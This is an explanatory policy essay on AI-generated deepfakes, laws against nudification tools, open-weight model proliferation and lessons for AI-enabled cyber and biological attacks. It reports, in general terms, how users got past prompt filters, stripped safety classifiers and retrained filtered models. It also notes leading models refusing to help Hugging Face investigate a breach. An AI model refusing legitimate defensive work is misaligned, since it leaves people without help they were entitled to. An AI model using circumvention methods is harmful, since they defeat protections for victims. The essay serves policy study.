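Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She denied withdrawing, Meta removed the video, and she won with about 63% of the vote. Because the candidate and newsrooms can contradict a false withdrawal within hours, it is much easier to disprove than a fake recording of a private conversation.

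In the United States, political organisations have begun to publish deepfakes openly. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee released an AI video, with a small label, in which the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, appeared to speak words he had said to a reporter but never on camera. *The Right to Lie with AI?* (Stewart and Littau, 2026) counts 20 states with laws on election deepfakes, but The American Prospect (2026) reports that most of these laws only require disclosure, so a labelled video like this one would generally satisfy them.

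Stricter laws face constitutional obstacles. Stewart and Littau explain that the First Amendment strongly protects false political speech under *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a man who lied about winning a medal. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. The American Prospect's April 2026 article also quotes a call for platforms to renew their 2024 election-safety commitments.

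Nobody seems to have published a count comparable to Kapoor and Narayanan's for the midterms of November 3, 2026. A month after the vote, there is no good evidence that deepfakes decided a race, but researchers have had little time to look. Video generators have improved so much since 2024 that findings from that year may not apply to 2026.

### Why the effects were smaller than feared

Mitigation probably explains only a small part of the result. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the 2024 election, but many of those requests were probably jokes. People it refused could use open models or Grok, which had been drawing the candidates with few restrictions since August. Indicator's first audit showed that platforms' labels were still unreliable a year later. If these safeguards had been preventing a large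 number of fakes, some of those fakes should have appeared anyway, because the safeguards were so incomplete.

The evidence for simple alternatives to AI is much stronger. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an education group, in which fakes made without AI appeared seven times as often as AI-made ones during the American campaign. One such video slowed down Kamala Harris's speech so that she seemed to slur her words. A better forgery adds little when a crude edit is enough, which explains why AI changed so little but doesn't show that misinformation as a whole was harmless.

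Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that demand limits the effect of election fakes. People tend to accept false stories that fit what they already believe, and partisans already had plenty of these, so additional fakes compete for the same audience. This fits the 2024 evidence, but they infer it from how misinformation generally spreads and did not measure it in voters. They note that it may apply best to polarised races in which the parties have similar resources.

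Poor measurement can't hide a very large effect, but it can easily hide a small one. Suppose researchers compared voters who had seen a fake with voters who had not, and wanted an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift in a candidate's support. In an evenly split electorate, they would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 157,000

people in each group, and would have to assign them at random, because people who see a fake online may already differ from those who don't. Half a point can decide a close election. The 2024 evidence therefore makes it unlikely that deepfakes swung many votes, mainly because older methods of deception were already cheap and plentiful, but it can't rule out an effect in a close race.

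## Can the tools still be restricted after open release?

People can mislead voters without AI, but few could make a convincing fake nude before AI tools were available. Restricting the tools should therefore do more to reduce intimate deepfakes than election fakes. In 2025 and 2026, governments partly returned to restricting tools, years after open models had made the underlying capability available online for free.

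### What the EU banned

The broadest attempt is an amendment to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists forbidden practices. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned supplying or using AI systems in the EU that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers systems that make CSAM. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) traces the amendment to an initiative by members of the European Parliament and says that Grok drew more public attention to the problem than any of the small nudification sites.

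According to the conditions Jarovsky quotes, the ban applies to a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also applies to a general-purpose generator if the provider lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification. The recitals to the European Union's amendment, which explain its purpose, list safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

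A provider can therefore stay within the law even if users sometimes get around its filter, as long as it fixes the gaps that are discovered. A stricter rule would have been hard to meet because, as Köver notes, people can get around the prompt filters of OpenAI and Google too.

The Grok scandal helped produce the ban, but the ban covers only pictures that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The recitals exclude realistic pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered. The ban would therefore apply to the nude pictures that people made on Grok's own website, but not to most of the bikini pictures that Grok posted on X, however strongly the women in them objected.

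It also leaves out most of the people who make the images. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the duties on users don't apply to individuals acting for purely personal reasons. A schoolboy who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate can be prosecuted only if his country has a suitable criminal law, while the AI Act applies to the app's provider.

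Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever is *lower*, and nearly every nudification business is probably small. For such a company,

Maximum fine = the smaller of €35 million and 0.07 × annual turnover

For an operator with a turnover of €2 million, that is €140,000, or about 26 days' revenue. The operator might treat this as a cost of doing business, so the ban's effectiveness depends more on whether authorities can cut a site off from its European customers.

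### The first three days

On the morning the ban took effect, Mantzarlis and Shultz of Agora found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy. According to NewsIreland.EU, Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned the research, and the only site that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. One site is weak evidence, but an operator legally based in the EU has more reason to worry about an EU regulator than one based elsewhere.

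A site that opens may still be legal, because the ban allows tools that reliably collect the consent of the person shown. So the researchers also uploaded a photorealistic picture of a woman who doesn't exist to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing her without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites mainly asked users to confirm consent by ticking a box or clicking past a warning.

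Mantzarlis notes that this doesn't settle what the sites do with real photos. It is still strong evidence that their consent checks don't work, because a site has no obvious way of knowing that the woman in a realistic picture is invented, and a working check should have stopped the upload. To settle the question, Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process images, or permission to test them with real photos that volunteers have donated for the purpose.

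Enforcement is divided between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, and some countries are barely ready. Germany's regulator has received more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act, Köver reports, but that work covers far more than nudification. Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only five months before the ban. Austria had not named an authority, according to a press release from the Austrian Greens (Grüne, 2026).

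The European Commission started with companies it can reach. On the first day of the ban, it sent formal questions under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they keep people from finding and downloading nudification apps, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Its guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027. Unsurprisingly, no authority seems to have fined anyone in the first three days.

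### Britain, Australia and the United States

Other countries have gone after suppliers with quite different laws.

| Where | What triggers action against a supplier | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Supplying a tool for intimate deepfakes or CSAM, or a general generator without adequate safeguards | Nine of ten leading sites still open on the first day |
| Britain | Supplying a nudification tool; adapting a model to make CSAM | Offences passed in April 2026; one earlier fine over age checks |
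| Australia | Failing to prevent child exploitation material | One provider withdrew three services |
| United States, federal | Having no process for removing intimate images on request | Warning letters to 12 sites |
| Italy | Processing people's personal data unlawfully | An order against one service in October 2025 |

Britain treats supplying nudification tools as a crime, so a convicted supplier can face more than a fine. But the ban may not be in force yet. Parliament passed it in April 2026, and in July The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* still described it as planned for the end of the year.

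In November 2025, Ofcom fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 for failing to keep children out, plus £5,000 for not answering a request for information, according to Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*. The operator had blocked British users soon after the investigation began. The block did more than the fine to protect potential victims in Britain, although people could still reach the site with a VPN.

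Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warned a British company in September 2025 that people were using its services to make child exploitation material, some of it showing Australian students. The company withdrew all three services from Australia, where they had been getting about 100,000 visits a month. The regulator's head, Julie Inman Grant, said she believed this would have a "tangible impact" on the number of children harmed. That is plausible, because teenagers are less likely than adults to have other tools ready, but nobody has published figures on where those visitors went.

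American federal law doesn't forbid the tools. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* reports that the FTC's letters in May 2026 concerned only the sites' lack of a removal process. A site could therefore comply by adding a removal request form and still generate fake nude images of people.

Lawsuits have restricted some of the tools. Ding and colleagues list local suits against nudification apps among the American responses. In the best known, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024, and the office said the following June that ten were offline or no longer opened in California. Marsh mentions that Meta also sued one provider for advertising on its platforms. Ads for other providers kept appearing, since a lawsuit binds only the company that loses it.

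MLex reported that Italy's data protection authority barred a nudification service from processing Italians' personal data. A photo of someone's face is personal data, and the person in it hasn't agreed to this use, so this approach doesn't require a law on deepfakes.

### When a repository bans the models

All of these measures target finished services, many of which run on open models that anyone can download from public repositories. At least two of the ten sites that Mantzarlis tested label one of their models as Qwen, an open model from Alibaba.

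Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors. This was a large change, because Hawkins and colleagues had counted more than 34,000 "Celebrity" variants on the site. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a much larger repository. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that they were still there more than a week later. It also found a model made to generate sexual images of a teenage-looking actress.

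Those 5,000 are about 15% of the variants that Hawkins and colleagues had counted by the end of 2024, though the two counts don't cover exactly the same files. Many others must survive on private machines or smaller sites, but the ban probably removed most of the models from the place where a newcomer would have looked for them. The re-uploads show that one repository's rules achieve much less if another doesn't enforce its own.

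Hugging Face has rules against intimate deepfakes, and according to Biometric Update it changed its terms after a warning from the Australian regulator. In July 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, tested the site's Spaces, tools that run in a web browser and require no graphics card or skill. Seven of the nine most popular image editors undressed a woman in an AI-generated picture after one plain request. Only 3% of the Spaces they audited showed any sign of checking the finished pictures.

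AI Forensics also measured demand by setting up an image editor that recorded requests but produced no images. It logged more than a thousand requests in a week, and the group classed 73% as sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and 6.7% targeted a minor. The group had not advertised the tool for adult use. An AI model did some of the sorting. The figures count requests, not users, and people who got no picture may have tried several times. Even allowing for these limits, a free editor with no checks seems to attract many abusive requests.

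The Next Web reports that supporters of open source argue that a repository is not a nudification service, and that if Hugging Face is responsible for what people do with its files, so are GitHub and every cloud provider. This argument is fair for files that people download and run elsewhere, but weaker for Spaces, where the software runs on Hugging Face's own service and the company can check requests and results much as OpenAI does.

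A host could also test tools before abusers find them. Testing for nudity alone would catch much lawful adult material. In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul propose checking whether the person in the uploaded picture is still recognisable in the explicit result, since a tool that undresses a particular person has to preserve the face. In a letter to Hugging Face published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), a US senator asked what review a tool had to pass before the public could use it.

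The EU ban covers some of this, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't extend to Article 5. Köver explains that anyone who strips the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the result as if it were a new system. That rule is sensible for companies but does little about anonymous uploaders. Shultz and colleagues had asked for the ban to cover the misuse of open models and the pages that link politicians' names to the tools, and for hosts, payment companies and domain registrars to have duties of their own.

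### Could developers have prevented more?

The models that regulators and repositories are dealing with reflect choices their developers made before release. Casper, Ding and several others argued in 2025 that a small number of open image models had caused most of the harm, because their developers trained them on web data that included pornography and released them with weak safeguards. They saw the same pattern emerging with video. Cui and colleagues later traced most of the material in their 4chan study to a few open models, which fits this account.

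Developers could have filtered the training data. A model trained without sexual images is bad at making them, as users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 complained. Filtering out images of children instead would harm more legitimate uses, such as making family pictures and school scenes. Neither filter is complete, and Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still generate CSAM after developers had filtered the data.

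Filtering is not permanent either, because users can train the missing content back in, and one person can do this for many others. In a hypothetical case where restoring sexual content takes a skilled person 100 hours and 10,000 others download the result, the effort comes to 36 seconds per download. Filtering on its own is therefore a weak barrier wherever people can share the restored version freely.

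Filtering still changes what a repository can do. If the original model can make fake nudes, the host must either remove a model that millions use for other things or leave the capability available. If only a variant with that capability restored can make them, the host can remove that variant and keep the rest. A filter and an active host are considerably more useful together than either is alone. Stable Diffusion had neither in 2022.

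The order of releases matters too. If Stability AI had filtered the training data for the first version of Stable Diffusion as it did for the second, users who disliked the filter would have had no unfiltered version to go back to. It is too late to do this for still images, but the opportunity arises with each new capability, most recently video. The developers of open video models could have started with filtered data, when the history of image models was already well known.

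Developers could also have lengthened the adaptation buffer by releasing in stages and withholding the weights while others prepared. But the American rule on removing intimate images took effect almost four years after Stable Diffusion's release, and no company would have waited that long while its competitors released their models. A delay of several months could have helped only with measures that were nearly ready.

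A third possibility is a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. Researchers can make an image model "forget" a concept, but others have often restored it with a little more training, and no published method seems to hold against a determined user. People also value open models largely because they can adapt them, so the safeguard has to block one kind of adaptation and leave the others easy.

The EU's wording may give developers a new reason to build safeguards that are hard to remove. Providers have to allow for users who get around a safeguard without "significant technical modification". Switching off a separate safety classifier, as Stable Diffusion's users could, hardly seems significant, while retraining a model on thousands of pictures probably is. If the final guidelines adopt this reading, a company that ships a complete open image tool with a detachable filter would be at risk, and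 one that filtered its training data would be much safer. The recitals soften this by stating that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, with open-source release as an example.

### Would someone else have released it anyway?

The main objection is that restraint by one developer changes little. Ding and Suresh describe tools that didn't depend on the large image companies. Open-source face-swapping models have circulated since 2017, and almost 200 nudification programs have been built around them and similar models. Safeguards designed for companies like OpenAI don't fit these programs. A filter for forbidden words can't help when the user supplies only a photo, and testing for harmful outputs is pointless when the program is meant to produce them. The programs didn't need a huge dataset either. Stable Diffusion's was about 28,000 times larger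 than the collection of faces that one leading face-swapping program used.

So filtering Stable Diffusion would not have prevented intimate deepfakes, but it might well have made them cruder and less common, since Ding and Suresh also observe that pictures from the older tools often look fake. Crude fakes do harm too, but the older tools could also do less, and an operator who now sends customers' photos to Qwen presumably does so because it works better than earlier tools.

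The objection is also weaker when applied to all companies than to just one. Black Forest Labs would have released Flux whatever Stability AI did, and Alibaba would have released Wan. But very few companies have trained an open generator good enough to dominate this kind of abuse. A rule that bound all of them, or a norm that the main repositories enforced, wouldn't need thousands of people to cooperate. It would need Chinese developers to comply, however, and they have less to fear from a European fine than a company with offices in Germany does.

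Restrictions would also burden legitimate users. Filtering nudity from the data makes a model worse at classical painting and anatomy, and adults lose a lawful way to make erotic art of invented people. According to Köver's summary of its position, AlgorithmWatch has warned that holding open-model developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. That is a good argument against unlimited liability, but a weaker one against a duty to take specific, affordable steps, such as removing known abuse images and not training on pornography when the model is meant for general use.

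### Who the restrictions still reach

None of these measures can stop someone who has a good graphics card and saved copies of the models. A ban does not delete those copies, so the remaining options are threatening prosecution and removing pictures after the person has shared them.

Restrictions can still work on people who rely on a service. A nudification site needs hosting, payment processing and a place in search results, and Mantzarlis found that the leading sites still depended on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google on the day the ban began. Most customers can't or won't run a model themselves, since they are paying for something they could get for free. Blocks like the Australian one work on them, at least until they find another site, and so would proper checks on the tools that Hugging Face hosts.

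Some of those who lose a service will ask a hobbyist instead, but most requests on the 4chan board seem to have gone unanswered.

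## What does the case predict for AI that helps with biological or cyber attacks?

Blocking a nudification site does some good even if many of its customers switch to another site, because those who give up make fewer fakes. The same reasoning may fail for a model that helps people shut down power grids or make biological weapons, because a single customer who finds another supplier could do enormous damage. Since 2022, people have disagreed about how far the history of deepfakes applies to such models.

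### The warning of 2022

Casper and colleagues meant their forum post on DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion partly as a warning about later systems. They expected other developers to copy video generators, text models and autonomous agents and give them away just as quickly. They thought regulators should concentrate on the companies that develop a capability first, because inventing takes far more money and talent than copying, so there are fewer companies to watch. They also thought those companies should build narrower systems, restrict access, and count copying by others among the foreseeable downsides of what they publish.

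One commenter took the argument further and wrote that if others copy every powerful system, the danger depends only on the least safe developer. Others objected that society accepts cameras although some people use them for sex crimes. One suggested that lawmakers restrict harmful uses of image generators rather than the technology itself, as they largely do with gene editing. Legislators eventually took roughly that approach to deepfakes. Such laws offer less protection against a biological attack, which is already a serious crime and which the attacker may not expect to survive.

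A better objection is that image generators were unusually cheap to copy. Stability AI's founder put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, and a leading language model costs more than a hundred times as much. That cost could have kept imitators away for years, but *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the average gap between the best open and closed models was about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open model 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. The pattern that Casper and colleagues saw in images has therefore held for much more expensive systems.

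### Controlling access or preparing to lose control

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. Under their plan, as Toner describes it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, governments would track advanced chips, companies would secure model weights, and developers would add safeguards that make models less likely to assist an attack.

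The case for waiting to see how people misuse a model and then responding, as governments did with deepfakes, depends on how much damage one failure could do. For AI that helps with biological or cyber attacks, this approach could be disastrous if there are enough terrorists that some will try, nobody can reliably stop them today, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people.

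Toner accepts those premises but thinks the plan would fail. She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the most advanced models at a given time, which regulators can find because few organisations can afford to build them. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, and it gets cheaper to reach every year. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

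A policy that tries to keep a fixed capability scarce therefore has to watch more actors, and smaller ones, each year. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land was a suspect because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

Toner proposes using the adaptation buffer instead, which is the period when people can foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers can't do it yet. Governments can lengthen this period by delaying open releases, so that a capability becomes widely available later, or by improving forecasting, so that defenders can start earlier. Her examples of what to do during the buffer are helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, building new AI abilities into defensive software, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring,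 though she says she is not an expert in either field.

She also names the idea's main weaknesses: the buffer may be too short for the work, and a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much more capable, as fine-tuning did with Stable Diffusion. A Lawfare article adds that a buffer provides time but no strategy for using it, and compares it to a Covid lockdown without a vaccine.

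Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who examined the election fakes of 2024, want most of the effort to go into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such physical bottleneck. Lasting control of AI would require governments to license open models and perhaps restrict what researchers publish. It would also depend on a single barrier, which could fail if one breakthrough made training cheaper.

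Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software, fearing that it would help criminals, and later rolled back the rules. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have also been free to download for years. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, because defenders know their own systems better.

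The main reply is that language models may be a much larger change than those programs were. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, warns that attackers have stronger incentives to automate than defenders and face fewer barriers. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, which would make any list of what it can't do obsolete. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that at one point 15-year-olds knocked major websites offline.

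The positions are closer than the labels suggest. Toner favours delaying open releases of the most advanced capabilities, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time. Toner also finds that many people who call for nonproliferation want a delay of a year or two when pressed. The remaining disagreement is mostly over whether governments should ever ban the release of an open model and, if so, for how long.

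### How long the response took

Resilience depends on institutions acting in time, and their response to deepfakes is one indication of how fast they act. Times in the table start from August 22, 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public.

| Response | Date | Months after the release |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales criminalise sharing intimate deepfakes | January 2024 | 17 |
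| The TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes US law | May 2025 | 33 |
| The Act's 48-hour removal duty begins | May 2026 | 45 |
| The EU's ban on nudification tools begins | December 2026 | 51 |

In cybersecurity, defenders may have about half a year before a new capability becomes widely available. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated in October 2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the scores behind that estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

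Congress took about five times as long as that gap to pass a law, and the EU took about eight times as long to pass its ban. Both periods came after the capability was widespread, whereas Barry's gap comes before. To have protections in place on the day an open model appears, legislators have to finish all their work within the gap.

The 33-month lag exaggerates how long legislation takes, since Congress wasn't working on the problem for most of that time. Senator Cruz introduced the bill in June 2024, and it was signed 11 months later. Even that is longer than Barry's gap, and the platforms got another year to comply. But counting from 2022 understates the delay, since the first federal law came about 90 months after the Reddit forum of November 2017.

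Governments can act much faster after a scandal. South Korea toughened its law within about two months of the news about Telegram chat rooms, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok within two weeks of the surge in undressed pictures. In both cases, the harm was already widespread. With biological weapons, governments might not feel the same urgency until after an attack.

### A buffer in practice

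In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company did not release it to the public but gave defenders access through Project Glasswing, which began with 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations, according to Just Security. Anthropic offered them $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

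Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues judge that it, too, has strong abilities to build complete attacks without human help. If so, the buffer lasted between four and five months, about as long as the 138 days between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Barry's estimate is longer partly because Barry counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had been out for about two months. But the two models were not quite equal, since Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's index.

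The gap between open and closed models seems to be narrowing. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June and preceded GLM-5.3. On 70 short tasks, it did as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. Open models from most of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show how the models would fare against a well-protected company.

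The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but well behind the strongest closed American models.

Defenders used the buffer unevenly. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that Mythos and similar models made it much faster to find flaws but not to fix them. Even a published fix can help attackers before users install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from fixes for a popular web browser and build working attacks before the fixes reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced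 tools, whereas Project Glasswing began with about 50.

The US government's response was less steady. In June it banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month, according to Lawfare. That same week, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interpreted a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands.

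Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the current limits excessive and likely to harm security in the long run. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that after a breach involving OpenAI's models, Hugging Face wanted AI help with its investigation, but the leading American models declined, so it used GLM-5.2. This is the same Misuse-Use Tradeoff, except that here the filter may refuse the person repairing the damage.

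### What a 90% defence leaves

The different stakes can be put in numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that people attempt a million small abuses and ten catastrophic attacks, and that defences stop 90% of each. About 100,000 small abuses still succeed, which is a great deal of suffering but 900,000 cases fewer than with no defence. For the catastrophic attacks, what matters most is whether any succeeds at all. If each attempt has a 10% chance independently of the others, then

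Chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or 65%. On average, the defence does equally well in both cases, since it reduces the expected number of successes by nine-tenths, from a million to 100,000 and from ten to one. The difference is that a society can survive 100,000 small abuses, terrible as they are for the victims, while one catastrophe may be unbearable. To bring the chance below 5%, the defences would have to stop about 99.5% of attempts.

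No single measure against deepfakes has come near that, but a second defence can stop much of what the first lets through. The table assumes that attackers start six months after they get the model and try every six months for five years. It also assumes that the second defence also stops 90% of the attempts that reach it.

| What happens | Attempts facing one layer | Attempts facing two layers | Chance that at least one succeeds |
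|---|---|---|---|
| One layer throughout | 10 | 0 | 65% |
| Developers delay the release by six months, but nobody builds a second layer | 9 | 0 | 61% |
| Developers delay the release by six months, and the second layer is ready in time | 0 | 9 | 9% |
| No delay, and the second layer takes 33 months | 5 | 5 | 44% |

Delay alone lowers the risk by about four percentage points. Nearly all the benefit comes from what defenders build during the delay, which supports both Toner's argument and Lawfare's criticism of it. A second layer still helps if it arrives as late as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did, but five attempts have already happened by then.

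The 9% is probably too optimistic. An attacker skilled enough to get past one layer is more likely than average to get past the next, so the layers won't fail independently. The number of attempts is even less certain, and it matters just as much. Five attempts against a single layer would give a 41% chance of at least one success, so a measure that discourages half of would-be attackers is very useful even if it never blocks an attempt.

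### Deepfakes, cyberattacks and biological attacks compared

| Feature | Intimate deepfakes | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a single harm | Severe for one person | Anything from one stolen account to a blackout | Possibly thousands or millions of deaths |
| Tolerance for failures | High in practice, at the victims' expense | High for ordinary break-ins, low for power grids and hospitals | Close to none |
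| Materials and skill | A photo and a website | A computer, and skill that AI increasingly supplies | Materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill |
| Chance to intervene before harm | Very short, mostly within the tool itself | From the discovery of a flaw until someone exploits it | Several steps, from buying materials onward |
| Reversibility | Platforms can remove copies, but people have seen them | Operators can restore systems but can't recall stolen data | Treatment can limit an outbreak but can't undo deaths |
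| Who pays for defence | Victims, charities and platforms | Software makers, system owners and volunteers | Mostly governments |

The need for materials may be the most important difference. Someone making an intimate deepfake needs nothing that a seller could refuse to supply, apart from the tool. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that, even with an AI's advice, a biological attack requires practical know-how and several difficult steps, including getting materials and using specialised equipment. Governments can act on those steps now, for example by requiring better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI. Anderljung and Hazell note that export controls under the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly restrict the chemicals more than the knowledge of how to make weapons from them.

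These checkpoints are harder to monitor than nuclear ones. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, Michael O'Hanlon writes that biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive buildings that make nuclear arms control easier. Attempts to create a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention have had little success. O'Hanlon still thinks that screening users of advanced DNA-synthesis tools is promising. The physical bottleneck exists, but someone has to build and pay for the checkpoint.

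Cyberattacks, like deepfakes, require few materials. But defenders have an advantage that deepfake victims lack, because AI that finds a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can then fix it. Once everyone installs the fix, that flaw is gone, whereas removing one intimate deepfake doesn't prevent another. This advantage depends on people installing fixes promptly, and Ament and colleagues showed how quickly an attacker can exploit a delay.

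Funding may explain some of the slow response. A power company gains from protecting its own network, but the volunteers who maintain widely used free software get little in return. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress fund this maintenance and help small firms and local utilities. Vaccines and disease monitoring protect everyone, so no single company has much reason to pay for them. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have neglected such defences because these investments require many agencies and lawmakers to cooperate, while restricting a few AI companies can take a single executive order. Defences against biological attacks could therefore arrive even later than the laws on deepfakes did.

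### Open models and biology

There is less public evidence about what open models can do in biology than in hacking. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the adaptation buffer for this capability had already begun.

The buffer may now be over. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. Those closed models came out more than a year after OpenAI's warning. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. If a widely available model has reached the level that OpenAI described, the buffer lasted at most about 16 months. That is far from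 certain, because answering test questions well doesn't mean that a novice could follow the advice in a laboratory.

Some developers test for the worst case before they release a model. In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that the result was still less capable than its closed o3 model. But developers can only test the techniques known at the time, and people will keep adapting a released model for years.

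Filtering the training data looks more promising for biology than it did for images. For the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper (one of the three who wrote the 2022 warning) and several others removed documents on dual-use biology before training a fairly small language model. They then tried to teach it the missing knowledge. The model resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, far longer than models whose developers had added safeguards after training. Its other abilities did not noticeably suffer from the filtering.

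Filtering an image model is easier to undo than filtering biological knowledge out of a model, probably because anyone can collect thousands of nude pictures, while few people can gather specialised biological texts and judge which ones matter. Someone with that expertise may not need the model's help, but could still restore the knowledge and share the altered model, as hobbyists did with image models.

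O'Brien and colleagues found that even after filtering, a model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering is also likely to work less well for hacking, which draws on the same programming skills that make a model useful. Filters on user requests face a similar problem. Anthropic said in 2026 that, as far as it knew, no developer had built safeguards strong and precise enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone.

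### Which lessons carry over

Open release is as irreversible for a hacking model as for an image generator. Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, it conceded that it would not be able to control how people modified or used them, Axios reported. Laws and defences also take a long time to build, so work on them should start when a dangerous capability becomes foreseeable. With Stable Diffusion, governments made the mistake of waiting until an open model appeared.

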